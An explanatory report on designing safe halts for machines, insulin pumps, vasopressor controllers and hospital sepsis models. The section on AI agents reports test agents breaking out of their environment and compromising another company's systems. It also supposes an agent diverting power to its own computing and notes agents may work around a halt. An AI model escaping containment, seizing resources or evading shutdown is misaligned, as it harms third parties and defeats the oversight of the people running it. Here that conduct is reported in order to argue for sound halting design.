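# Kill switches and safe halting for AI systems in healthcare, logistics and critical infrastructure

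## What does it mean to halt an AI system safely?

A kill switch is a control that quickly halts a machine or program, overriding its normal operation. The familiar example is the red button on a factory machine, but people now also use the term for AI systems, such as software that adjusts a patient's insulin, scores hospital patients by risk, steers a warehouse robot or a truck, or helps run a power grid. The term also covers AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and accounts so that they can carry out multi-step tasks themselves. Halting any of these systems means ending or suspending what it is doing. A person, a fixed rule or another machine can do this.

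Halting an AI system is easy to get wrong because somebody usually depends on what it does. A chatbot can stop mid-sentence without harming anyone, but an insulin pump that stops working, or a truck that stops in a motorway lane, may do more damage than the fault that prompted the halt. The EU AI Act requires that a person can bring a high-risk AI system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar, and most of the engineering goes into reaching that safe state.

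### The parts of a halt

A safe halt has four parts, and a designer has to get each of them right. The trigger is the measured condition or human command that starts the halt. The stopping action ends the activity, such as by applying a brake, closing a valve or revoking a password. The safe state is the condition the system must then reach, in which the risk to people is acceptably low. The fallback takes over the task once the AI has stopped, and could be a preset dose, a simpler controller or a person.

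One part can fail while the others work. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the trigger failed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how high-pressure alarms reached the control room, where staff attributed them to an old problem with water in the vent pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The stopping action can also cause harm itself. OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, warns in its technical manual that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop a robot's arm on a worker. The manual also lists springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders as places where a robot stores dangerous energy, which can remain after the mains power is cut.

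A safe state can fail too, as it did in a railway disaster that involved no AI. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, and the air slowly leaked from the brakes. Just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The train had stopped normally, and as Perez points out, the Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train once it is standing still.

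To illustrate the missing fallback, Perez imagines an AI agent that allocates energy. The agent diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Someone successfully halts the agent, but the plants still need days to recover, and the population has nothing else to drink. Such dependence on desalination is real. In September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

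### The emergency stop on a machine

Machine builders have the most exact rules for halting safely. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. ANSI, the American standards body, lists the permitted controls: a palm button, a wire, rope or bar, a handle, or a foot pedal without a cover. Once triggered, the stop overrides every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protective functions such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire.

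The machine then stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not start the machine, only allow a separate start command, because the person resetting the button may not see a colleague whose hand is still in the press. Much server software, by contrast, is designed to restart a crashed program automatically within seconds. A kill command that such a restart can undo would not meet ISO's requirement.

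ISO also requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The designer has to work out beforehand whether stopping could make things worse, so that a frightened bystander doesn't have to. The button may start a predetermined shutdown sequence, and equipment such as magnetic clamps and brakes may stay powered where releasing them would be dangerous. A button may stop only one section of a line if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards. The standard exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it forbids using the button as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

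Some AI systems in hospitals and utilities probably cannot meet the rule that an operator should be able to press the stop button without thinking. When the right response depends on a patient's condition or the load on a grid, a button with one fixed effect will sometimes do the wrong thing, so a trained person has to choose the response.

How the machine comes to rest is a separate decision. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, leaving the machine to coast or drop. Category 1 slows the machine under control and cuts the power once it has stopped. Category 2 also slows it under control but leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how one robot arm can use all three. According to Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, the risk assessment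 and the machine's function determine which categories a machine needs.

*How machines stop in emergency situations*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, gives an example for each stop category, written with the corresponding American standard in mind. A fire calls for category 0, because all that matters is getting out. A cold mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension, calls for category 1, so that the drives can release the tension gradually. Cutting the power suddenly would leave the sheet taut and liable to snap. Category 2 suits a machine whose hydraulic oil has to keep circulating while it is stopped. The article does not count category 2 as an emergency stop, which makes sense, since a machine whose motors still have power can move again.

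The IEC wrote these categories for motors, but they also apply loosely to software. Killing a process resembles a category 0 stop and carries the same risk of leaving something half done. Letting a program finish writing a record before it loses its access resembles category 1. Pausing an agent that still holds its passwords resembles category 2, so operators should not treat it as an emergency stop.

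### Designing for faults and silence

In a fail-safe design, a fault or loss of power itself puts the system into its safe state, without a stop command. On a heavy truck, air pressure holds the parking brakes off against strong springs. If an air line bursts, the pressure drops and the springs apply the brakes. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, and if the power fails, the rods fall into the core. Emergency stop buttons usually work on the same principle. A current flows through the button's circuit while the machine runs, so a broken wire stops the machine just as pressing the button would.

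A system that needs a continuing supply of anything to stay stopped is safe only while that supply lasts. The train at Lac-Mégantic was held partly by compressed air, and it rolled away after the air leaked out. A spring can hold a brake on indefinitely without a supply.

Messages can be fail-safe too. Victorian railways warned drivers with detonators, small charges clipped to the rail that exploded when a wheel passed over them. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required a driver who heard a detonator and then saw no further signal to treat that absence as a danger signal.

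All of this assumes that the system can quickly reach a safe state by ceasing to act. An aircraft in flight has no such state. Its designers need a fail-operational system, which keeps a reduced function running after a fault because stopping outright would be dangerous. A common arrangement compares the outputs of three identical units. If one unit disagrees with the other two, the system carries on without it. If the remaining two then disagree, the system can't tell which is right, so it disengages and leaves the task to the fallback. This arrangement costs more than a spring, and it provides extra time more than safety, because the system still has to come to rest somewhere eventually.

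A watchdog is a separate timer that starts a halt when the system it monitors stops sending a regular signal, for example because its computer has frozen. Suppose a controller must send a pulse every tenth of a second and the watchdog cuts the machine's power after three missed pulses. If the controller crashes, the power goes off in about a third of a second, with no human involved. A dead man's switch applies the same idea to a human operator. A boater wears a cord that shuts off the engine if they fall overboard, and a lawnmower's blade stops when the user lets go of the handle.

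Both devices detect only a missing signal. An AI model that recommends a wrong dose every five minutes, on schedule, will not set off a watchdog. Catching that error requires a trigger based on the output itself or its effects, which is much harder to specify than a missing signal.

### The time budget

A halt that comes too late is no halt at all. From the moment a danger becomes detectable, four delays add up. Detection lasts until a sensor or a person notices. Decision lasts until a rule or a person commits to stopping, action until the brake or valve has operated, and settling until the system has actually reached its safe state. Together they must take less time than the hazard needs to cause harm:

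$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{settle}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Take an invented case. An AI controller at a waterworks is filling a tank with disinfectant and, through some fault, does not stop. An alarm mark sits 90 centimetres below the rim and the level rises one centimetre a second, so 90 seconds separate the mark from a spill. The level sensor reports every 10 seconds. An operator needs 60 seconds to read the alarm and decide, the valve takes 15 seconds to close, and liquid left in the pipe runs on for another 10. The sum is 95 seconds, and the tank overflows. (Someone who put in the sensor's average delay of 5 seconds would get exactly 90 and might talk themselves into a draw. Budgets need the worst case.)

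There are several ways to fix this. A rule that closes the valve within one second, without waiting for the operator, cuts the total to 36 seconds. Keeping the operator but pumping at half speed extends the time until the hazard occurs to 180 seconds. Lowering the mark by 30 centimetres gives 120 seconds, but ordinary filling will cross a lower mark more often. If such a crossing stops the pump, it causes a spurious trip, which is a halt when nothing dangerous was happening. Operators who see many spurious trips stop taking trips seriously.

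Slowing a pump so that it can be halted safely follows an old practice. Perez notes that physics sets the time a train needs to brake and no rule can shorten it, so regulators set speed limits and distances between trains that allow them to stop in time.

Mechanical delays are short on modern machinery. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* calls for a pressure-sensitive safety mat to respond in under 100 milliseconds (printed there as "m/sec"). On the IRC5, an industrial robot controller, a category 1 stop removes power after the motors have braked for about one second, according to the product manual's chapter *Protective stop and emergency stop*. People account for most of the delay. The timeline in an earlier edition of the emergency stop standard, ISO (1996), separates a person's awareness that a stop is necessary from the start of the stop, and the time between the two can far exceed the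 mechanical delays.

On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button had not changed, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked. Even trained people often fail to stop when they should. Perez cites aviation research showing that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to go around.

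### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, each with a typical machine, and asks of each what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. The escalator is the simple kind because anyone can see the hazard, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping is generally safe. Even so, an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for years because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

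A process plant is harder to stop safely than an escalator because an abrupt halt is itself dangerous. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps those forces in check. Cutting the power at the wrong moment may cause the very release that the operator wanted to prevent. The plant therefore has to shut down in a set order, through operators' responses to alarms, an automatic safety instrumented system that is separate from normal control, and relief valves behind that. This requires trained people and measured thresholds, whereas a bystander can stop an escalator. Much of medicine is closer to the process plant, since a patient still needs the treatment after the machine has stopped.

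Stopping a train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so under the 1898 railway rules the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying detonators as he went. Today a passenger alarm pulled at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations the train keeps going and the driver chooses where to stop, so that people can get out safely. This sensible design can still go wrong, as it did at Holland Park station in London in 2013, when smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers how it would work. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

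Perez claims that the railway is difficult to stop in a different way from the plant, not that it is harder to stop. The fourth kind, the AI agent, has all the earlier difficulties, and control over it is also divided. The company that built the model, the business that deployed it and the operator of the servers can each stop only part of it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

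Perez adds that an agent, unlike a train, may work around the halt, though he grants that the experiments behind this concern show that this is possible, not how common it is. His practical answer relies on a language model only producing text, such as a request to send an email, while a conventional program holds the email account and carries out the request. Whatever the model produces, someone who controls that program can revoke its password, close the account or cut the connection. Even then, the halt is incomplete until someone has dealt with the tasks the agent scheduled and the instructions it already sent to other systems, because these will run without it.

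## How does an automatic medical device stop without harming the patient?

An automated insulin delivery system can be unsafe whether it is on or off. It adjusts insulin doses day and night for people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin and must take it for life. Insulin is the hormone that lets the body take up sugar from the blood. Too much lowers blood glucose, and a severe low can cause a seizure or unconsciousness. Too little lets glucose rise, and after enough hours without insulin the blood becomes acidic, a dangerous condition called ketoacidosis.

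### The insulin loop and its halting rules

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump worn on the body delivers it. Each dose changes later readings, which change later doses, so engineers call this a closed loop. In the common hybrid version, the user still enters meals and gives the extra insulin for them.

Two trial protocols detail the halting rules of one such system, the University of Cambridge's FlorenceM, which automates insulin delivery: Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017), *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, and Musolino, Allen and colleagues (2019), *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month ... insulin delivery*. The algorithm runs on an Android phone and sends the pump a new temporary insulin rate every 10 minutes, with a default glucose target of 5.8 millimoles per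 litre (mmol/L). The target range in both trials is 3.9 to 10 mmol/L.

The algorithm may not exceed a maximum rate, and it suspends delivery when the sensor reads 4.3 mmol/L or less or when glucose is falling rapidly. The pump can also suspend delivery on its own, at a threshold that Musolino and colleagues initially set at 3.9 mmol/L and later allowed to range from 2.8 to 5.0. At 5.0, the pump acts before the algorithm does. The pump receives the sensor's signal directly, so it can still suspend delivery when the phone is out of range or has crashed. Bally and colleagues explain that in earlier systems, a pump that lost its connection kept running at its preprogrammed rate and did not suspend automatically if glucose fell.

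That preprogrammed rate, the basal rate, is the steady background dose that a pump user needs even when not eating. If the sensor readings stop, the pump returns to this rate within 30 minutes.

| What has happened | What the pump does | Automatic protection against a low |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works, and glucose is at or below 4.3 or falling fast | Stops delivering | The algorithm's rule and the pump's own suspension |
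| The phone is lost but the sensor works | Returns to the basal rate within 30 minutes | The pump's own suspension |
| The sensor is lost | Returns to the basal rate within 30 minutes | None |

In the last case, a person has to notice and prick a finger to measure glucose. Both trials excluded anyone living alone and required a housemate or relative who could call for emergency help and knew how to give glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The trials therefore tested the device in households with a trained helper, and their safety results apply least well to people who live alone.

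### Why stopping insulin takes hours

An insulin pump can stop in seconds, but the insulin already under the skin can't be removed. Suppose a woman uses 48 units of insulin a day, half of it as background (basal) insulin delivered at 1 unit an hour. Basal insulin makes up roughly 30% to 50% of the daily total, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues, 2025). Assume that each unit eventually lowers her glucose by 2 mmol/L, that it works evenly over four hours, and that the basal rate exactly balances the sugar her liver releases. The effect of real insulin peaks and tails off, so these figures show the pattern and are not a guide to treatment.

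At ten in the evening she takes 2 units that she turns out not to need. At midnight the sensor reads 4.3 and the pump suspends. One of the 2 units is still working and will lower her glucose by another 2 mmol/L before it is spent. Had the pump carried on, she would have reached 2.3 at two in the morning. With the suspension, her glucose *t* hours after midnight, for the first two hours, is

$$G(t) = 4.3 - t + \frac{t^2}{4}$$

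The middle term is the leftover dose, which lowers her glucose by 1 mmol/L an hour. The last term is the benefit of the halt, which starts small because insulin withheld a few minutes ago would barely have begun to work. Her glucose is 3.55 mmol/L at one o'clock and reaches its lowest point, 3.3 mmol/L, at two.

The halt has left her glucose 1 mmol/L higher but still below the target range. In the time budget from the previous section, detection, decision and action take minutes here, while settling takes two hours. Because settling is so slow, the trigger has to be set above the glucose level that does harm, a rapid fall has to be a separate trigger, and she should eat something sugary rather than rely on the pump alone.

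If the pump stays off too long, her glucose can rise too high. If delivery resumes at two, the 2 missing units let her glucose climb back to 6.3 by six o'clock, close to the algorithm's target. If it resumes at four, the same calculation gives 10.3, just above the range. A suspension lasting until eight withholds 8 units and gives 18.3, above the 16.7 threshold for significant hyperglycaemia used in both trials. By then ketoacidosis is a real concern. Pump users have less protection against it than people who inject long-acting insulin, because a pump delivers only rapid-acting insulin and leaves no slow-acting reserve under the skin.

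### What trials can show about suspension

In an earlier randomised trial cited by Bally and colleagues, suspending the pump at a preset threshold significantly reduced hypoglycaemia (low glucose). There is also good evidence for the closed loop as a whole. Bally and colleagues list five comparisons from randomised home studies that lasted 7 to 84 days. Participants spent 67% to 76% of the time in the target range with a closed loop and 48% to 66% without one, a gain of 10 to 19 percentage points in each comparison.

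Neither FlorenceM trial was designed to measure how much the halting rules contribute. The 2017 protocol called for 84 people aged six and over to use either the closed loop with pump suspension or an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor for three months, with automatic suspension switched off in the second group. If the loop group did better, suspension might account for some or nearly all of the difference. The 2019 protocol has the same ambiguity because it compared six months of the loop with usual care in about 130 children and adolescents. Separating the two effects would require a third group that used suspension without the loop.

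Both trials planned to count suspensions and to record severe lows and ketoacidosis, so they could at least detect serious harm in either direction. But a count of suspensions doesn't show how many were spurious trips, because that depends on what the person's glucose would have done had the pump kept running.

A computer simulation can show how to stop a device without harming a simulated patient, because it can run the same night twice. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated trial that checked the stability of an insulin controller on 300 virtual patients. The model has 13 differential equations for glucose and insulin and 26 adjustable parameters, and the researchers created each patient by drawing a set of parameters from a statistical distribution. The results are only as good as the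 model, which leaves out events such as a patient rolling over in bed and dislodging the sensor unless someone has programmed them in.

The trials also had halting rules. In the 2017 trial, one severe blood sugar low related to the closed loop was enough to withdraw a participant, while the 2019 protocol set the limit at two severe lows. In both, an outside safety board could recommend suspending or ending the whole study.

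### When the fallback rate is wrong

Returning to the basal rate is safe only if that rate is correct. Gasca Garcia and colleagues state that all current closed-loop systems fall back on it after a failure, and they doubt that it is usually correct. The traditional way to set it is a series of fasting tests at different times of day, each lasting 6 to 12 hours. Clinics now seldom do this and instead adjust the rate from glucose readings. The rate may then stay the same for months, even in children, whose needs change quickly.

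The researchers reanalysed about 45 days of records from each of 12 adults. They removed the stretches that looked like meals and measured how far glucose drifted in each hour of a composite day. With a perfect basal rate, it would not drift at all. By that standard, 286 of the 288 hourly values indicated a wrong setting, with changes ranging from a fall of 25.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL, about 1.4 mmol/L) to a rise of 46 mg/dL (about 2.6 mmol/L).

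The 99% error rate overstates the problem, because almost no real hour shows a drift of exactly zero. The absolute drift averaged about 200 mg/dL over a day, or around 8 mg/dL an hour, which most people would not notice. The method's precision in recognising meals is also only about 74%. The largest hourly drifts are more troubling, because they could continue for as long as the fallback lasts.

If the same woman's pump has a preset of 1.3 units an hour when she needs 1.0, and her sensor fails at bedtime with her glucose at 7.0 mmol/L, she receives 2.4 units too many over eight hours. By morning, about three-quarters of the excess has taken effect and her glucose is 3.4 mmol/L, with a further fall of 1.2 mmol/L to come. The pump cannot suspend delivery because it has no glucose readings. A working loop would have corrected for the wrong preset every 10 minutes, so she might have worn the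 pump for months without discovering the error.

Some devices also rely on the basal rate during normal operation. The Tandem t:slim uses it in its control algorithm, and the Omnipod 5 reverts to it when glucose has been high for a set time.

### When the sensor is wrong

The algorithm's suspension and the pump's suspension are not independent protections, because both depend on the same sensor. If the sensor reads too high, neither will act. The trials had participants compare the sensor with a finger-prick before breakfast and the evening meal, and recalibrate if the gap exceeded 3.0 mmol/L. A sensor showing 7.0 when the true value was 4.2 would pass that check, although the pump should already have suspended. The investigators derived the 3.0 limit from simulations of the risks, so they evidently accepted some error of this kind.

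A sensor that reads too low causes the opposite failure. In November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care wrote to customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could show glucose well below its true level. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, later put the recall in its most serious class. As of 7 January 2026, Abbott had counted 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Eight weeks earlier the count was 736 injuries and the same seven deaths, and none of the deaths occurred in the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reported that about 3 million sensors were affected and that about 60 of the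 injuries known by December had happened in the United States.

The harm that the FDA describes came through people's own decisions. Someone who sees a false low reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. The counts don't separate these users from people whose sensor was controlling a pump, so they can't be used as an injury figure for automated delivery. But the same fault would also make an automatic pump that relied on the reading stop insulin when the patient needs it. If the woman in the example were really at 9.0 and her sensor read 4.0, the pump would suspend insulin, as its rule requires. A six-hour suspension would withhold 6 units and raise her glucose towards 21.

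Limiting how long a suspension may last would reduce this damage, but it would also restart insulin in people whose glucose really is low. An alarm would also help if it woke someone who then checked with a finger-prick instead of trusting the sensor. Under the 2017 protocol, participants were to recalibrate only if the sensor read too high, while the 2019 protocol covered errors in both directions.

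### When the fallback is a clinician

In an operating theatre or intensive care unit, an automatic device usually has no preset dose to return to, because the right dose an hour ago may be wrong now. Several research systems automatically adjust vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, mostly by narrowing the blood vessels. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews the designs and failures of these systems.

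Vasopressors act far faster than insulin delivered under the skin. A dose of phenylephrine takes effect in one to three minutes, and a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes effect in three to five. A mistaken dose is therefore quicker to correct, but a patient who depends on the drug can deteriorate within minutes if delivery is interrupted.

The simplest system in the review ran phenylephrine whenever a patient's systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) was below its starting level, and stopped it when the pressure rose above that level. It kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target. The fallback was a clinician, who had to interrupt the system in 7 of 60 patients (about 12%) because the monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the inflatable cuff.

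The fallback depends on a clinician answering the alarm and taking over quickly. A blood pressure cuff may give one reading a minute, and Felippe and colleagues recommend notifying the clinician after two missed readings in a row. In ordinary care, clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond once pressure has fallen. If they answer an alarm no faster, the patient has gone four minutes without a controlled dose before anybody acts, and the drug needs another minute or more to work. The actual delay could be shorter or longer. The review found that studies often describe alarm handling and takeover but seldom measure them.

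Communication between controller and pump failed in two of the studies. According to the review, a pump may keep following an outdated command, in which case stopping the controller does not stop the drug. Restarting can also be dangerous. Many of these systems use a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which sets the dose from the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. If the signal drops out and the controller keeps adding up an error it cannot correct, it may give far too much of the drug when the connection returns. Engineers call this integral windup and prevent it by limiting or freezing the sum.

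More elaborate control does not necessarily make a handover less likely. A system called DIVA used simple rules to choose between two vasopressors, based on continuous pressure readings from a finger cuff. Its successor, ADIVA, also adjusted the speed of each dose to the trend in pressure, but its median error was 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for DIVA, probably because it reacted to noise in the signal. PID systems reached errors of 3% to 5% and kept hypotension, or low blood pressure, below 2%, compared with 12% to 26% under manual control. They also got a cleaner signal, from a catheter in an artery, so their results can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

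These good results make the handover harder in one respect, because a clinician who rarely has to adjust the drug gets less practice and may watch the monitor less closely. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) lists loss of awareness, complacency and fading skills among the concerns raised at an FDA workshop on automated treatment. One response is to have the machine calculate each change and a clinician approve it. The clinician then knows the patient's state when the machine fails, but every adjustment has to wait for approval. None of the ten fluid systems in that review set its own treatment goal or decided by itself to begin or end therapy.

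Switching off a machine that adjusts anaesthetic gas or a ventilator's oxygen is unsafe during an operation, since the patient may wake up or stop getting enough oxygen. The automatic adjustment can stop while the machine keeps running at a fixed setting, but a clinician still has to judge whether that setting suits the patient.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The current American guidance, FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers insulin systems, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and automatic blood-pressure control. It is final but not binding, so manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way. A revised quality-management regulation took effect on 2 February 2026, and FDA advises manufacturers to check it alongside the guidance.

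The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating "due to detection of a fault". An undetected fault does not trigger the fallback, as the false lows show. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers examine sensor accuracy, drift and delay, decide how the algorithm should respond to poor or missing data, and where necessary monitor the sensor and pump for faults. It warns that a sensor accurate enough to use alone may not be accurate enough to control a closed-loop device. Manufacturers that use another company's sensor should also review its recalls and injury reports. For a pump maker using the Libre 3, those would now include Abbott's.

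Manufacturers should describe every fallback mode when they apply to market a device. The user should be able to see which mode the device is in and when it changes. The device should also communicate the conditions for starting an automatic mode and the patient's state when one ends. The person taking over needs to know how much drug the patient has already had, as well as that the machine has stopped.

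The guidance covers testing through animal studies, computer simulation, trials of how people use the device, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real equipment treats a simulated patient. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal faults that a pure simulation would miss, such as a pump that ignores a lost connection. During clinical studies, the FDA wants manufacturers to record how the device operates, including when faults occur and fallback modes begin, and to examine how users respond. These records could provide the missing figures on takeover times. The design should also let investigators trace a failure to its root cause.

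Most of the devices described here use conventional control rather than machine learning. FlorenceM predicts glucose with equations for the effects of insulin and meals, which it adapts to the individual. The vasopressor systems mostly use thresholds, written rules or PID control. Researchers have tried setting insulin doses with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The FDA asks makers of learned controllers to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, but leaves other details to discussion with the agency.

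FlorenceM's suspension rules are simple thresholds that could work the same way with a learned algorithm, provided the algorithm could not alter them. They would detect dangerously low glucose, but they would miss an algorithm that gave one group of patients slightly too little insulin every day, because those patients' glucose would never fall to 4.3. Finding that error requires statistics from many patients, the same kind of monitoring that hospital prediction models need.

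## When should a hospital switch off a prediction model?

A hospital prediction model estimates a patient's risk of some event, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do about it. Unlike the insulin loop, the model doesn't deliver treatment, so switching it off takes seconds and rarely puts anyone in immediate danger. Knowing when to switch it off is harder. No alarm sounds when a model begins to miss patients, and one missed patient proves little, because a good model misses some too.

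A well-documented case is the sepsis model offered by Epic Systems, a large American maker of health-record software. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. It kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score passes the hospital's chosen threshold. The FDA did not have to review the model before hospitals began using it.

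### What the Michigan validation found

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means the model would give a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

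Pew reports that the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was about 0.33. It also produced alerts for thousands of patients who did not have sepsis. In only 7% of sepsis cases, the model flagged a patient who had not received timely antibiotics. The 7% figure matters most in deciding whether to switch the model off, because it comes closest to measuring what the staff would lose.

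Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan researcher accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise. The choice of definition affects any shutdown rule, because the same month of alerts can pass or fail depending on when the hospital decides sepsis began.

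### Why Michigan paused the alerts

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that a Michigan hospital deactivated its sepsis model in April 2020 because it was producing too many spurious alerts during the pandemic. The hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of the letter's authors chairs, made the decision. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) confirms the pause, dates it to between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission, and says that it followed complaints from nurses.

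The letter's explanation is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to train a model and the patients it now scores. The pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis because many feverish patients now had a virus. Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious because they counted alerts without checking whether the alerts were correct. The share of patients at the 24 hospitals who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the third week before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%.

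Cancelled elective surgery explains part of the rise, because it left the hospitals with sicker patients on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would have given a rate of only 14%. Daily alerts rose to 1,363. The extra alerts came from newly admitted sick patients, false alarms or both, and the counts don't show how many came from each.

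The pause was defensible whether or not the alerts were accurate. Even accurate alerts are of little use if there are more than staff can answer, and a response designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19. But a failure that nurses could see triggered the pause. Ward staff don't notice when a model fails to send an alert, and it took a study of ten months of records to establish how many cases this one missed.

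### What has happened to the model since

Michigan later turned the model back on, although Finlayson and colleagues had written of "decommissioning" it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version was again producing live alerts there before the hospital replaced it with version 2 in late 2024. Epic had released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own records. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

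The new version is clearly better. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure on both measures. The results probably overstate the model's performance a little. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

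Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital therefore can't rely on another's alert threshold, and it should be equally wary of using another's rule for shutting the model down.

### How to set a shutdown threshold

A hospital that wants such a rule has to choose a performance measure, a minimum score, a measurement period and an action to take if the model falls below the minimum. The minimum should depend on how well the hospital would do without the model. Suppose nurses recognise 11 of 20 sepsis cases in time without the model, and 13 with it, even after its performance has declined. Switching it off would then mean two fewer patients are diagnosed in time, and the hospital has to weigh that loss against the model's false alerts.

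The rule also needs a limit on false alerts. If it sets only a minimum sensitivity, staff can meet it by lowering the alert threshold, which brings back the flood of alerts that Michigan stopped.

Small numbers make any such rule unreliable. Take a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month and a rule that halts the model when its observed sensitivity falls below 0.65. Catching 13 of 20 is exactly 0.65, so the rule fires when the model catches 12 or fewer. If the model's true sensitivity is *s* and the cases are independent, the chance of that is

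$$P(\text{halt}) = \sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{20}{k} s^k (1-s)^{20-k}$$

With a true sensitivity of 0.80, the rule fires wrongly in about 3% of months, which gives a 32% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If sensitivity falls to 0.60, the rule fires in about 58% of months, and there is a 7% chance that it will not fire for three months in a row.

| True sensitivity | Chance of a halt with 20 cases | Chance of a halt with 60 cases |
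|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.71 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.60 | 58% | 74% |

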